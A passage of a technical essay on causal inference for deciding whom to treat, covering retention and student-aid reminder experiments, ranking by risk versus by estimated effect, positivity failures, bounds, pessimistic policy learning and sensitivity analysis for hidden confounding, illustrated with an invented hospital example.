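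Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used machine learning on two field experiments to estimate which customers were likely to leave and which would respond to an attempt to keep them. According to Grewal's award announcement, *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, the experiments took place at a wireless provider and a membership organisation, and Ascarza compared the two ways of targeting customers by simulating them on the data. In both cases, targeting by response reduced simulated churn more than targeting by risk.

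Ascarza concludes that retention campaigns sometimes fail because companies contact the wrong customers, even when the offer is good. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* notes that later marketing studies found similar results.

*Segment Discovery* (2024) describes an online retailer that sent messages about additional services to customers with a high predicted risk of leaving. Using a randomised test, the researchers estimated that messaging only the 6.5% of customers with the highest estimated effects would improve retention by 2.35% relative to the old policy, and by 3.9% relative to messaging nobody. Customers with low estimated effects tended to react badly to the messages.

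The size of this gain is hard to believe. If the 3.9% refers to all customers, the whole increase has to come from 6.5% of them, so a promotional message must raise their retention by about 60% of the average rate, or 30 percentage points if average retention is 50%. The researchers chose the policy with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. The result is stronger evidence that the company was messaging some of the wrong people than of how much it could gain by stopping.

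High-risk customers can still be good targets. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), the subscribers who got discounts had a higher risk of leaving than those who didn't, yet more of them stayed for most of the period, so the discounts worked on high-risk subscribers. The smallest discounts had the largest effect on churn. Targeting subscribers by estimated effect might have worked even better.

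A ranking by effect also depends on which effect the company measures. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* points out that ranking customers by either risk or response ignores how much money each one brings in. An offer might easily persuade a customer to stay but cost more than that customer is worth. The paper instead ranks customers by the offer's effect on profit, and reports that in two field experiments this led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

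### Reminders about student aid

The most detailed comparison comes from *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, by Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess. American students have to renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the organisation ideas42 ran an experiment with more than 53,000 community college students. They sent emails and text messages to randomly chosen students, reminding them to apply by the June deadline.

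The reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and her co-authors then asked how much of the 2017 gain the university could have kept by reminding only half the students. They trained their models on nine-tenths of the students and tested the models on the rest, repeating this until every student had been in a test group.

The table applies their estimates to 10,000 students. After adjusting for students' characteristics, they estimate the full gain at 6.9 percentage points, slightly above the unadjusted difference.

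| Who gets a reminder | Extra students applying on time | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply | About 200 | Under a third |
| A random half | About 345 | Half |
| The half with the highest effects, according to a causal forest | About 470 | 68% |
| The half most likely to apply | About 490 | About 71% |
| The half with the highest effects, according to a simpler model | About 515 | About 75% |
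| Everyone | About 690 | All |

Targeting the students who seemed to need reminders most was worse than choosing students at random. Judging by the figures, a reminder raised applications by about 4 percentage points in the half least likely to apply and by nearly 10 points in the other half. The researchers think that a reminder works best on students already close to applying, and that those unlikely to apply need more than a text message.

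This failure has a different cause from the misleading risks in the phone study. The researchers built their model using only students who had received no reminder, so it estimated each student's chance of applying without one, as it should, but that chance was still the wrong basis for choosing whom to remind.

Splitting students by whether they were still enrolled when the reminders went out separated large effects from small ones almost as well as splitting them by the causal forest's estimates. The reminders did less for students who had already dropped out. The effect also seemed to vary somewhat among those still enrolled, but the estimates were noisy.

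The ranking mattered little in this case because reminders cost little and the researchers found no evidence that they put anyone off applying, so the university could remind everyone. It would matter more for an expensive service, such as individual appointments with an adviser. But the university couldn't assume that the same students would benefit most from those appointments, because an adviser might help students whom a text message doesn't.

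The researchers add that a university that cares more about the students least likely to apply could give their outcomes more weight when choosing whom to remind.

### A precise risk or a noisy effect

The main argument for ranking by risk is that risks are much easier to estimate than effects. If half of 1,000 students get a reminder and about 40% of the 1,000 apply on time, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for the overall application rate and about 3.1 points for the reminder's effect. Estimating the effect as precisely as the rate would take about four times as many students. Effects also usually vary less between people than risks do, which makes the differences harder to detect.

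Athey and her co-authors had this problem even with 25,000 students. When the causal forest's estimated effects for two groups differed by 10 percentage points, the real effects differed by about 7.6 points on average. In one version of the analysis, the quarter of students with the highest estimated effects gained slightly less than the next quarter, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

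Whether this noise matters more than using the wrong criterion depends on the amount of data and on how benefit relates to risk. Suppose the invented hospital tests a new drug on two groups of patients, giving it to a random half of each. Without the drug, 30% of one group and 20% of the other would die. The hospital wants to give the drug to the group that benefits more. The table shows how often it would choose the wrong group:

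| Ranking and size of trial | Drug lowers risk by 6 points in the high-risk group and 4 in the other | Drug lowers risk by 4 points in the high-risk group and 6 in the other |
|---|---|---|
| By risk, 200 patients per group | 5% | 95% |
| By estimated benefit, 200 patients per group | 40% | 40% |
| By risk, 20,000 patients per group | Almost never | Almost always |
| By estimated benefit, 20,000 patients per group | Under 1% | Under 1% |

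With 200 patients per group, ranking by estimated benefit is only slightly better than choosing at random. Ranking by risk is much better if higher-risk patients benefit more, and much worse if they benefit less. A larger trial reduces the noise in the estimated benefits, but if higher-risk patients benefit less, it also makes a hospital that ranks by risk more likely to choose the wrong group.

The hospital can't tell from untreated patients alone which column it is in. Athey and her co-authors similarly point out that someone could have argued for sending reminders first to the students least likely to apply or to those most likely to, and that only the experiment showed which was better. Finding out which group to start with takes far less data than estimating an effect for every kind of student. With effects of about 4 and 10 percentage points in the two halves, an experiment with roughly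 8,000 students would probably have been enough.

### Combining the two

The policy that kept 75% of the gain uses predicted risk to estimate effects. A random forest first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder. Then a logistic regression estimates how reminders change that chance:

log-odds of applying = a + b · (predicted log-odds without a reminder) + c · A

Here A is 1 for students who got a reminder and 0 for the rest. The researchers need to estimate only three numbers, a, b and c, from the outcomes of the experiment, because the forest already summarises each student's characteristics. Training the forest requires data only from students who got no reminder, so a university could use old records.

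The model assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. If that amount is 1.5, a student with a 50% chance of applying then has a 60% chance, a gain of 10 percentage points. A student with a 5% chance gains only about 2 points, and one with a 90% chance gains about 3. The model therefore puts students with a middling chance of applying at the top of the list. In the data, the students with a low chance came last.

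Athey and her co-authors say this simple model substantially outperformed the causal forest. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the gain kept were 67% to 84% for the simple model and 60% to 77% for the forest. These intervals overlap considerably, so the simple model's advantage over the forest is less certain than the difference between either policy and targeting the students least likely to apply.

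The simple model can't represent a treatment whose effect differs among students with the same chance of applying. It would fail with the drug described earlier, which does nothing for patients whose illness has a different cause. So the researchers also tried a *hybrid* model, which adds the causal forest's estimates to the regression. The regression gives those estimates little weight if they are mostly noise and can give them almost all the weight if they are informative.

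The hybrid did about as well as the simple model on the real data, or slightly worse. To see when it would be useful, the researchers simulated outcomes for 22,192 students and varied how much the effects differed between students:

| Variation in effects, relative to the causal forest's estimates | Best policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much, or the same | Simple model | Close to the best |
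| Twice as much | Causal forest if few students get reminders, simple model if many do | Between the two |
| Three times as much | Causal forest | As good as the best |

When the researchers halved the number of students, the causal forest was clearly best only when effects varied widely. These simulations start from the researchers' own estimates, so they can't show how much effects vary elsewhere. They do support using a hybrid when an institution doesn't know in advance how much effects vary, because a hybrid avoids the worst mistakes, though it may do slightly worse than the best method.

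Simple and hybrid models still need an experiment to learn what the treatment does. A model built on predicted risk did beat a more flexible model of effects, but because it also used the experiment, that finding is not a reason to rank people by risk alone. Fernández-Loría and Provost's advertising example comes closer to supporting ranking by risk alone, because a model of who would buy without an ad chose targets better than a model of the ad's effect.

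### Outside marketing and education

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* cites comparisons of the two approaches in other fields. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues study whether to aim help at the most deprived people or at those it would affect most. Kosuke Inoue, Athey and Yusuke Tsugawa compare treating high blood pressure in the patients at highest risk with treating it in those likely to benefit most.

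The evidence for any ranking also looks weakest for blood pressure. In two large trials, Yadlowsky and colleagues could not show that any of their five rankings, by risk or by effect, did better than chance.

### Testing the policies themselves

The results for *Retention Futility*, *Segment Discovery* and the student reminders all come from re-analysing experiments that assigned people to a treatment, not to a policy. The student results show how the policies would probably work on students like those of 2017. But the average effect nearly doubled in 2018, when more colleges took part and some students got texts they could reply to. The best students to remind might have been different that year.

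A live test avoids that guesswork but can easily be inconclusive. *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (2026) reports an online experiment in which a job-matching platform changed its recommendations for a random group of users to try to keep more of them. Their odds of leaving were 0.957 times those of the control group, which was not a statistically significant difference. The change was aimed at users who had been getting too little exposure, and the effects seemed to follow that pattern, but no result for a particular group was significant either. The experiment compared the new recommendations with the existing ones, so it doesn't show whether choosing by effect beats choosing by risk.

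If 10% of users would otherwise leave, an odds ratio of 0.957 lowers that to about 9.6%. An experiment would need roughly 90,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

A live trial can need far fewer people to compare a ranking by risk with a ranking by effect than to compare two rankings by effect. In the reminder study, about 38.5% of all students would have applied on time if the students least likely to apply had been targeted, compared with about 41.7% under the simple effect model. A trial with fewer than 4,000 students under each policy would have had an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Choosing between the simple model and the causal forest, which also estimates effects, would have taken more than 150,000 students under each.

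## What can be learned about cases that were always treated?

If an institution has always treated a certain kind of case, its records contain no evidence of what happens to such cases without treatment. Any estimate of the treatment's benefit for them has to come from an assumption. Suppose the invented hospital had sent all 2,000 asthma patients to intensive care instead of 95% of them, and everything else stayed the same. Their observed risk would be 6%. Their risk under ordinary care could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the benefit of intensive care for them could be anywhere from −6 to +94 percentage points.

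The records put tighter limits on the average benefit across all 20,000 patients. The 18,000 patients without asthma gain 4 points each, so the overall average must lie between 3 and 13 points. This range doesn't help a hospital decide whether asthma patients could safely go to an ordinary ward.

### Models return a single figure anyway

Most software gives no warning of this gap. Asked for an asthma patient's risk under ordinary care, a fitted model returns a number that it has borrowed from other patients:

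| Model | Risk under ordinary care | Benefit of intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on asthma and treatment | 9.1% | 3.1 points |
| Linear regression on asthma and treatment | 10% | 4 points |
| Decision tree fitted to patients in ordinary care | 12% | 6 points |
| Truth | 25% | 19 points |

The linear regression assumes that intensive care lowers asthma patients' risk of death by the same 4 percentage points as everyone else's. The logistic regression assumes that it changes their odds of death by the same factor as everyone else's. The tree can't split on asthma, because nobody in ordinary care has it, so it predicts a 12% risk for everyone.

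More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the linear regression's estimate of 10%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8.3% to 11.7%, which excludes the true value of 25%. With 100 times as many patients, the interval would narrow to about 9.8% to 10.2%.

### Rules and chance

Positivity can fail because a rule excludes some kinds of cases from an option, or because, by chance, none of the cases of some kind got it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) explain in *Positivity* that no amount of data is enough to work out the effect when a rule is the cause, whereas a chance failure only makes the effect hard to estimate from the data at hand.

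Medicine has many such rules. *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) gives the example of heart failure, which rules out common anti-inflammatory painkillers. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* mentions guidelines that rule out clot-dissolving drugs more than 24 hours after a stroke. Some of these gaps don't matter. A few people with a penicillin allergy get penicillin by mistake, but Zivich and colleagues point out that comparing them with allergic people who don't get it may be of no practical interest.

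Records alone can't show whether everyone in a group was treated because of a rule or by chance. Zivich and colleagues describe a hypothetical sample of 246 people in which all 15 people of one kind were treated. A rule may have required this, or each of the 15 may have had a 1% chance of going untreated. With a 1% chance each, there was an 86% chance that all 15 would be treated, and a researcher would need about 300 people of that kind to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one untreated. Someone who knows how staff made the decisions has to say which explanation is right.

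Even a larger sample may leave some gaps that arose by chance, because no sample contains people of every exact age and weight. Analysts then use a model to fill them, for instance by estimating the risk for untreated 55-year-olds from untreated people aged 54 and 56. This is often reasonable when the gap is due to chance, but it is riskier when a rule created the gap, because whoever wrote the rule probably thought that the people on one side of it differed from those on the other.

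### Finding the gap

The usual check is to estimate every case's propensity and compare the propensities of treated and untreated cases. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* recommends this for finding groups that analysts may need to exclude. In the invented hospital, 2,000 treated patients would have a propensity of 100%, and no untreated patient would have a propensity close to that.

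Extreme weights reveal groups that were almost always treated, as in the original version of the hospital example, but they may not appear when a group was always treated. If no asthma patient gets ordinary care, the largest weight among ordinary-care patients is only 1.1, which seems normal. The problem is visible in the sum of these weights, which is 18,000 even though the hospital has 20,000 patients.

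When the data have many features, someone has to search for the gap. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses decision trees, because gaps often come from business rules or regulations, which a tree can express as a few cut-offs. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) also uses trees, for studies of how a treatment works through an intermediate step, where positivity has to hold for that step as well as for the treatment. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) instead uses a few simple rules to describe the region that has overlap, so that policymakers can see which cases the evidence covers.

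Whether a flexible model shows a gap can depend on its settings. Zivich and colleagues describe fitting a random forest to their sample. If each final group in the trees must contain at least ten people, the estimated propensities look fine. If the minimum is five, the forest can estimate a zero probability of one option for some people, and calculating their weights then requires dividing by zero.

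Many researchers don't report checking whether positivity holds. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned it, while 20 reported a check.

### Why more features make overlap harder

Recording more features of each case makes it more plausible that the data include every common cause of treatment and outcome. But it also makes it easier to predict who got treated, and a case whose treatment is perfectly predictable has no overlap. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, argue that researchers underestimate how quickly overlap disappears as features are added.

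Suppose half of all patients get a treatment, and each of a set of yes-or-no features, unrelated to each other, is present in 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated ones. With one feature, every patient's propensity (the probability of treatment given their features) is either 40% or 60%. With ten features, 82% of patients have a propensity between 10% and 90%. With 100 features, only about 6% do, although each feature is still only weakly related to treatment.

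Many estimators need *strict overlap*, which means that every propensity lies between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. D'Amour and colleagues prove that no model can then predict treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η. They also prove a limit on how much treated and untreated cases can differ. If half the cases are treated and the p features are uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is

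average difference in means per feature ≤ √(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p

For η = 0.1, that is 0.27 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.027 with 10,000. Differences that small are plausible if most of the features are unrelated to treatment, but not if many are related to it.

The limit is looser for highly correlated features because they largely repeat the same information. Correlation causes a different problem when the treatment has several parts. If doctors nearly always raise the doses of two drugs together, the records contain hardly any patients with a higher dose of only one. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) explains that even a small change to one part can then create a combination that nobody has tried. Free text is harder still because the same text rarely appears twice.

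Dropping a feature can improve overlap without adding confounding if the feature strongly predicts treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. Which doctor was on duty may be such a feature.

### Asking a question the records can answer

*Trimming* means dropping the cases whose propensity is too close to 0 or 1. In the invented hospital, this removes the asthma patients and gives a benefit of 4 points, which is correct for everyone else. It says nothing about asthma patients unless the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and here it doesn't. Trimming can also discard most of the data. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most

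(1 − accuracy of the best model of treatment) / η

If a model can correctly predict whether a case was treated 98% of the time, at most 20% of cases have a propensity (probability of being treated) between 10% and 90%. In the example with 100 features, keeping only patients in that range would discard 94% of them.

*Overlap weights* do the same thing gradually. Each treated case counts in proportion to 1 − e(x) and each untreated case in proportion to e(x). This gives each group of patients with the same x the same weight as in the R-learner, and leaves out the asthma patients. It avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the result is an average over an unusual population, the patients whose treatment was most in doubt. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that both weighting and restricting the sample in this way change which effect the study estimates.

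Some practical questions need overlap in only one direction. To estimate what would happen if it extended intensive care to all untreated patients, the invented hospital needs treated patients who resemble them, which it has. It can therefore use its records to estimate the effects of any policy that keeps asthma patients in intensive care, but not of policies that move them out.

Another option is to ask about a small change in how often people get treated. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, multiplies each case's odds of treatment by a number δ, which turns the propensity e into

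q = δe / (δe + 1 − e)

With δ = 1.5, a 50% chance of treatment becomes 60% and a 5% chance becomes 7.3%. A chance of 0% or 100% doesn't change, so the method doesn't need positivity. In the invented hospital, the share of patients without asthma who go to intensive care would rise from 10% to 14.3%. About 770 more of them would go there, and there would be about 31 fewer deaths. All the asthma patients would still go to intensive care.

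Estimating the effect of changing the odds of treatment suits situations where practice shifts gradually, as when judges become slightly more lenient, and those where treatment is repeated. Kennedy calculates that a trial randomising treatment at ten time points would need nearly 12,000 patients for a 99% chance of seeing every possible treatment sequence, whereas the effect of changing the odds is a single curve however many time points there are. McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2022), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects*, estimate such effects separately for different kinds of case, and *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds* (2025) develops other weights for repeated treatment that adapt to gaps in the data.

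Kennedy acknowledges that these effects are "more descriptive than prescriptive". They describe how outcomes would change if treatment became a little more common, but they can't usually be used to decide who should get it. We learn nothing from them about treating the asthma patients, because the hypothetical change doesn't alter those patients' treatment.

### Bounds

A hospital deciding about asthma patients can report the range of answers that fit the records. The economist Charles Manski set out this approach in 1990. It starts from the fact that a risk must be between 0% and 100%, then narrows the range with assumptions that people can debate.

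Suppose intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived under ordinary care. Of the 2,000 asthma patients, 120 died in intensive care, so all 120 would also have died under ordinary care. Any number of the 1,880 survivors might have died under ordinary care too. The risk of death under ordinary care would therefore be between 6% (120 deaths) and 100% (2,000 deaths), and intensive care would reduce that risk by between 0 and 94 percentage points.

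This rules out harm but doesn't tell the hospital whom to put first, since the other patients gain 4 points. Stronger assumptions go further:

| Assumption about asthma patients | Risk under ordinary care | Benefit of intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −6 to +94 points |
| Intensive care never harms them | 6% to 100% | 0 to +94 points |
| In ordinary care, they would do no better than other patients | 12% to 100% | +6 to +94 points |
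| In ordinary care, their risk would be one to three times that of other patients | 12% to 36% | +6 to +30 points |

Assuming that asthma patients would do no better than others is enough to put them first. This is a *monotonicity* assumption, meaning that it specifies the direction of a difference but not its size. A doctor could reasonably reject it, even though it sounds obvious, because studies of treated pneumonia patients don't show that asthma raises the risk of death.

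When cases differ by degree, analysts can assume *smoothness*, meaning that similar cases have similar risks. Suppose a hospital grades pneumonia from 1 to 10 and sends everyone above grade 5 to intensive care. Patients at grade 5 have a 20% risk in ordinary care. If that risk changes by at most 3 percentage points per grade, it is between 17% and 23% at grade 6 and between 5% and 35% at grade 10. The data can't confirm the 3-point limit above grade 5, because nobody there got ordinary care. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses similar assumptions to bound the value of a whole policy.

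*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) shows that assumptions give a single answer exactly when any two accounts of the world that fit them, but imply different average outcomes, also predict different records. In the invented hospital, the records would be identical whether asthma patients' risk under ordinary care was 25% or 5%. To get a single answer, the hospital would need assumptions that rule out all but one possible value for that risk.

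### Changing a rule without making things worse

When an institution follows a fixed rule, it treats all cases of a given kind the same way, so its data contain no examples of the alternative. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. One part of the system adds up points for age and criminal record and flags anyone with four or more as at higher risk of a new violent crime, so everyone with five points is flagged and nobody with three is.

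The county ran a randomised trial with 1,891 cases. It randomised whether the judge saw the assessment, but it never changed the flag. The trial could therefore estimate the effect of showing an assessment with a flag for people with at least four points, and one without a flag for people with fewer. It couldn't directly show what would happen if the county stopped flagging people with five points.

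The researchers assume that these effects change only gradually from one score to the next, by at most three times the largest step they observed. This gives a range of possible effects for each untried combination of score and flag. They choose the rule with the best worst-case value. The existing rule's value doesn't depend on any untried combination, so the method keeps that rule unless another one is better even in the worst case. If the assumption is right, the new rule is no worse than the old one, apart from statistical error.

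The result depends on how bad a violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag, which may lead to someone being jailed. If the crime is less than 11 times as bad, the method raises the threshold from four points to six, which removes 95% of the flags. Otherwise, the threshold stays at four. When the researchers applied a similar method to the system's bail recommendations, the estimates were too noisy to justify any change.

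The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the researchers set the limit on each step by a rule of thumb and used 80% confidence intervals. The trial also found little evidence that flags had any effect, so the case for removing most of them depends largely on how undesirable a flag is assumed to be in itself. That is a reasonable argument for leniency, but people who disagree with the assumption would reach different conclusions from the same data.

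A cautious rule can also miss some of the possible improvement. In an artificial example, the researchers' rule improved outcomes by 2.5%, while the best possible rule would have improved them by 4.2%. In the invented hospital, the worst case for asthma patients in ordinary care is that they all die, so the method would keep them in intensive care. That happens to be the right decision, but the method would make the same one even if intensive care didn't help them.

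### Untried actions in logged data

The problem gets worse when a computer searches logged data for the best policy, because the search tends to pick the actions with the least data. Suppose the invented hospital uses weighting to compare two policies. One sends everyone to intensive care, and the other sends asthma patients to ordinary care and everyone else to intensive care. The estimate for the second policy counts asthma deaths only among those who got ordinary care. No asthma patients did, so it counts no asthma deaths, and the policy appears to save 120 lives. It would actually cause 380 more deaths, because 500 asthma patients would die instead of 120.

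Rarely tried actions also cause errors. Suppose 90% of patients survive on a drug that thousands have taken. Doctors have tried 20 other drugs on ten patients each, and each of these drugs has a true survival rate of 80%. There is about a 90% chance that all ten patients survived on at least one of the 20. If so, a program that picks the drug with the highest observed survival rate will choose a worse drug.

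*Pessimistic* methods subtract a margin of error from each estimate before comparing them. Ten survivors out of ten are compatible with a true survival rate as low as 74%, at the usual one-sided 95% level, while the common drug's rate is almost certainly above 89%. The pessimistic choice is therefore the common drug. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, apply this idea to whole policies. Let V(π) be the value of policy π, where higher is better, V̂(π) its estimate, and R(π) a margin large enough to cover the error for every policy at once. Their method chooses the policy π̂ with the highest V̂(π) − R(π). If π* is the best policy, then

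V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

The first and last steps hold because the margins cover the errors, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest score. The chosen policy therefore falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's margin. Bad policies can have huge margins without affecting this bound. A method that picks the highest estimate, however, needs good data on every policy it considers.

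Jin and colleagues' method requires the probability with which each past action was chosen. Online experiments usually record this, but hospitals rarely do. The method also can't identify a good action that nobody has tried. If the invented hospital had never sent asthma patients to intensive care, a pessimistic method would leave them in ordinary care with a 25% risk of death.

Offline reinforcement learning, which uses only logged data to train a system to choose actions that lead to high rewards, faces the same difficulty over a series of decisions. Pessimism is a common remedy there too, but Jin and colleagues note that the earlier methods they compare with theirs rely on assumptions about how outcomes depend on cases and actions. If those assumptions are wrong, the margins of error may be too small. In the review of intensive care studies, the reinforcement learning studies were generally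 less likely to mention their causal assumptions than studies that used standard methods for treatments over time.

### Randomising where experts are in doubt

The direct way to learn how always-treated cases would do without the treatment is to withhold it from some of them. If the invented hospital assigned 100 randomly chosen asthma patients to ordinary care, it would learn their risk of death under that care to within about 8 or 9 percentage points either way. But about 25 of them would die, compared with 6 if they had received intensive care.

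Those 19 deaths are the ethical objection to randomising. Cai and colleagues note that trials can be unethical when a treatment might harm people, and Ben-Michael and colleagues developed their method partly for cases where an experiment would be unethical. The objection is strongest when staff have good reasons to always treat a certain kind of patient.

The usual reply is that a trial is acceptable when informed experts disagree about which option is better, because nobody then knowingly gives a patient worse care. Without a trial, everyone could be given a treatment that doesn't work and bear its side effects, and nobody would find out. This reply doesn't justify randomising patients whom every doctor would send to intensive care, but it may justify randomising some of the others.

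Suppose doctors disagree about how to treat 400 of the 2,000 asthma patients, those with mild pneumonia. The hospital could assign a random half of the 400 to ordinary care and stop early if too many died. If their risk of death under ordinary care is 10%, the trial would measure it to within about 4 percentage points. The trial wouldn't directly measure the risk for the other 1,600, so the range for all asthma patients' risk under ordinary care would still be about 80 points wide, compared with 100 before the trial. But the doctors would know how to treat the patients they had disagreed about.

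Another opportunity arises when there are too few intensive care places and some patients have to go without. If doctors consider several patients equally suitable, a lottery is at least as fair as giving the place to whoever arrived first. It also gives each of them a known chance of receiving intensive care and of going without it, which later analyses need.

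## What if the reasons for past treatment were not recorded?

If doctors chose who got a treatment for unrecorded reasons, comparing treated and untreated patients can give the wrong effect, however many patients there are. The records contain patients who got each option and look alike on paper, but differ in ways that affect their outcomes. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication* when the condition that led a doctor to treat also affects the outcome. A failure of positivity is a different problem, in which no patients of a certain kind got one of the options.

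Suppose half of the invented hospital's 2,000 asthma patients have severe asthma, but the records say only "asthma". The averages are the same as before, but doctors now also take severity into account:

| | Severe asthma | Mild asthma | All asthma patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Risk of death under ordinary care | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk of death under intensive care | 10% | 2% | 6% |
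| Share given intensive care | 98% | 92% | 95% |
| Deaths in intensive care | 98 of 980 | about 18 of 920 | 116 of 1,900 (6.1%) |
| Deaths in ordinary care | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16 of 100 (16%) |

The true benefit is 19 percentage points, but the records show only 9.9. Ordinary care looks safer than it is because four-fifths of the patients who got it had mild asthma.

A prediction model trained on these records could still be perfectly calibrated. It would give asthma patients a 6.6% risk of death, or 6.1% in intensive care and 16% in ordinary care if it used treatment as an input. These figures would match the death rates of new patients as long as staff kept choosing treatments in the same way. If the hospital moved every asthma patient to ordinary care, the model that used treatment as an input would predict 320 deaths, but 500 patients would die.

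The hospital would still put asthma patients first, since 9.9 points is more than the 4 points other patients gain. But suppose doctors had sent all 1,000 severe patients to intensive care, along with 900 of the mild ones. The apparent benefit would be only 3.8 points, and the hospital would put the other patients first. Positivity would fail for severe patients, but nobody could tell from the records, which would still show 5% of asthma patients in ordinary care.

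### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known real example is hormone replacement therapy, a treatment for menopausal symptoms. Early observational studies suggested that it also protected women against coronary heart disease, so doctors increasingly prescribed it for that purpose. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) reports that women taking hormones in the observational study had 40–50% less heart disease. In the trial, researchers stopped the hormone treatment early because it was dangerously raising the rate of heart disease. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

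One common explanation is that the women who chose hormones also exercised more and ate better, and the records did not include these habits. This bias makes a treatment look better than it is, while confounding by indication usually makes it look worse.

The women in the two studies also differed in other ways, so hidden confounding may not explain the whole gap. *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding* (Kallus, Puli and Shalit, 2018) describes the trial's participants as younger and healthier, whereas Kallus and Zhou say the trial included few younger women. Age matters because hormones may slow the early stages of artery disease but make established disease worse.

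More detailed records reduce the problem. Kallus and Zhou point out that insurance claims list diagnoses but leave out doctors' notes on severity, which electronic medical records are more likely to contain.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Even with rich records, no test can rule out a hidden cause, but an analyst can use *sensitivity analysis* to work out how strong it would have to be to change the decision. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) traces one widely used version to a 2006 paper by Tan. That version limits how far a hidden cause can shift a patient's odds of getting an option.

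Let s be the share of patients with the same recorded features who got the option, and sᵤ the share among those who also have some hidden characteristic u. The analyst picks a number Γ, which is at least 1, and assumes that

1/Γ ≤ [sᵤ/(1 − sᵤ)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)] ≤ Γ

If Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. The correct inverse probability weight for a patient is 1/sᵤ, but the analyst can calculate only 1/s. Since 1/sᵤ − 1 equals (1 − sᵤ)/sᵤ, which is the odds turned upside down, the assumption gives

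1 + (1/s − 1)/Γ ≤ 1/sᵤ ≤ 1 + Γ(1/s − 1)

In the invented hospital, 5% of asthma patients got ordinary care, so 1/s − 1 = 19. Each of these patients stands for themselves and 19 patients in intensive care. A hidden cause could change the 19 to anything from 19/Γ to 19Γ. The 16 patients who died in ordinary care therefore stand for between 16 + 304/Γ and 16 + 304Γ deaths among all 2,000. (The survivors' weights adjust so that the total stays at 2,000.) The same calculation hardly changes the risk under intensive care, because 95% of asthma patients got it. Ignoring chance, the results are:

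| Γ | Risk under ordinary care | Benefit of intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9.9 points |
| 1.3 | 12.5% to 20.6% | 6.3 to 14.5 points |
| 1.6 | 10.3% to 25.1% | 4.0 to 19.1 points |
| 2 | 8.4% to 31.2% | 2.0 to 25.2 points |
| 2.6 | 6.6% to 40.3% | 0 to 34.4 points |

A hidden cause would need a Γ of about 1.6 to overturn the decision to put asthma patients first, and a Γ of about 2.6 to make intensive care useless for them. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges.

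These are worst cases, in which the hidden cause perfectly predicts who would die. Severity changes the odds of receiving ordinary care by a factor of up to 2.6, but it predicts death imperfectly, so the true benefit is 19 points, not 34.

It also matters whether the hidden cause made doctors more or less likely to send sicker patients to intensive care. The decision would be overturned if doctors had chosen the wrong patients for ordinary care, giving it to 7.8% of those who would die under it, compared with 5% of asthma patients overall. If the hospital is confident that its doctors sent the sicker patients to intensive care, the true benefit is at least 9.9 points and the decision holds. The decision would be less secure if doctors had also kept patients they thought were beyond help out of intensive care.

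Choosing Γ requires judgement. Kallus and Zhou suggest comparing the hidden cause with recorded features, such as by asking whether it could affect treatment as much as age does. In the invented hospital, having asthma multiplies a patient's odds of intensive care by 84. By that standard, 1.6 is small, and the hospital would need to rely on what it knows about how its doctors choose treatment.

### Policies that allow for hidden causes

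Kallus and Zhou use the same limits to choose a policy. They start with a baseline policy π₀, usually current practice, and look for the policy that compares best with it in the worst case:

π̂ = the π that minimises max over W of [V(π; W) − V(π₀; W)]

Here V is the average of a bad outcome, such as the death rate, and W is any set of weights that Γ allows. The baseline stays unless another policy beats it even in the worst case, as in Ben-Michael and colleagues' method for changing a fixed rule. Kallus and Zhou prove a similar guarantee against doing worse than the baseline, but it holds only if the real hidden causes are no stronger than Γ allows.

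The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose the invented hospital sets Γ at 2 for asthma patients and is sure that other patients gain 4 points. Asthma patients might gain as little as 2 points or as much as 25, so the method keeps whichever group the hospital currently puts first. The same records and the same Γ can therefore support opposite policies, and the value of the guarantee depends on how good current practice is.

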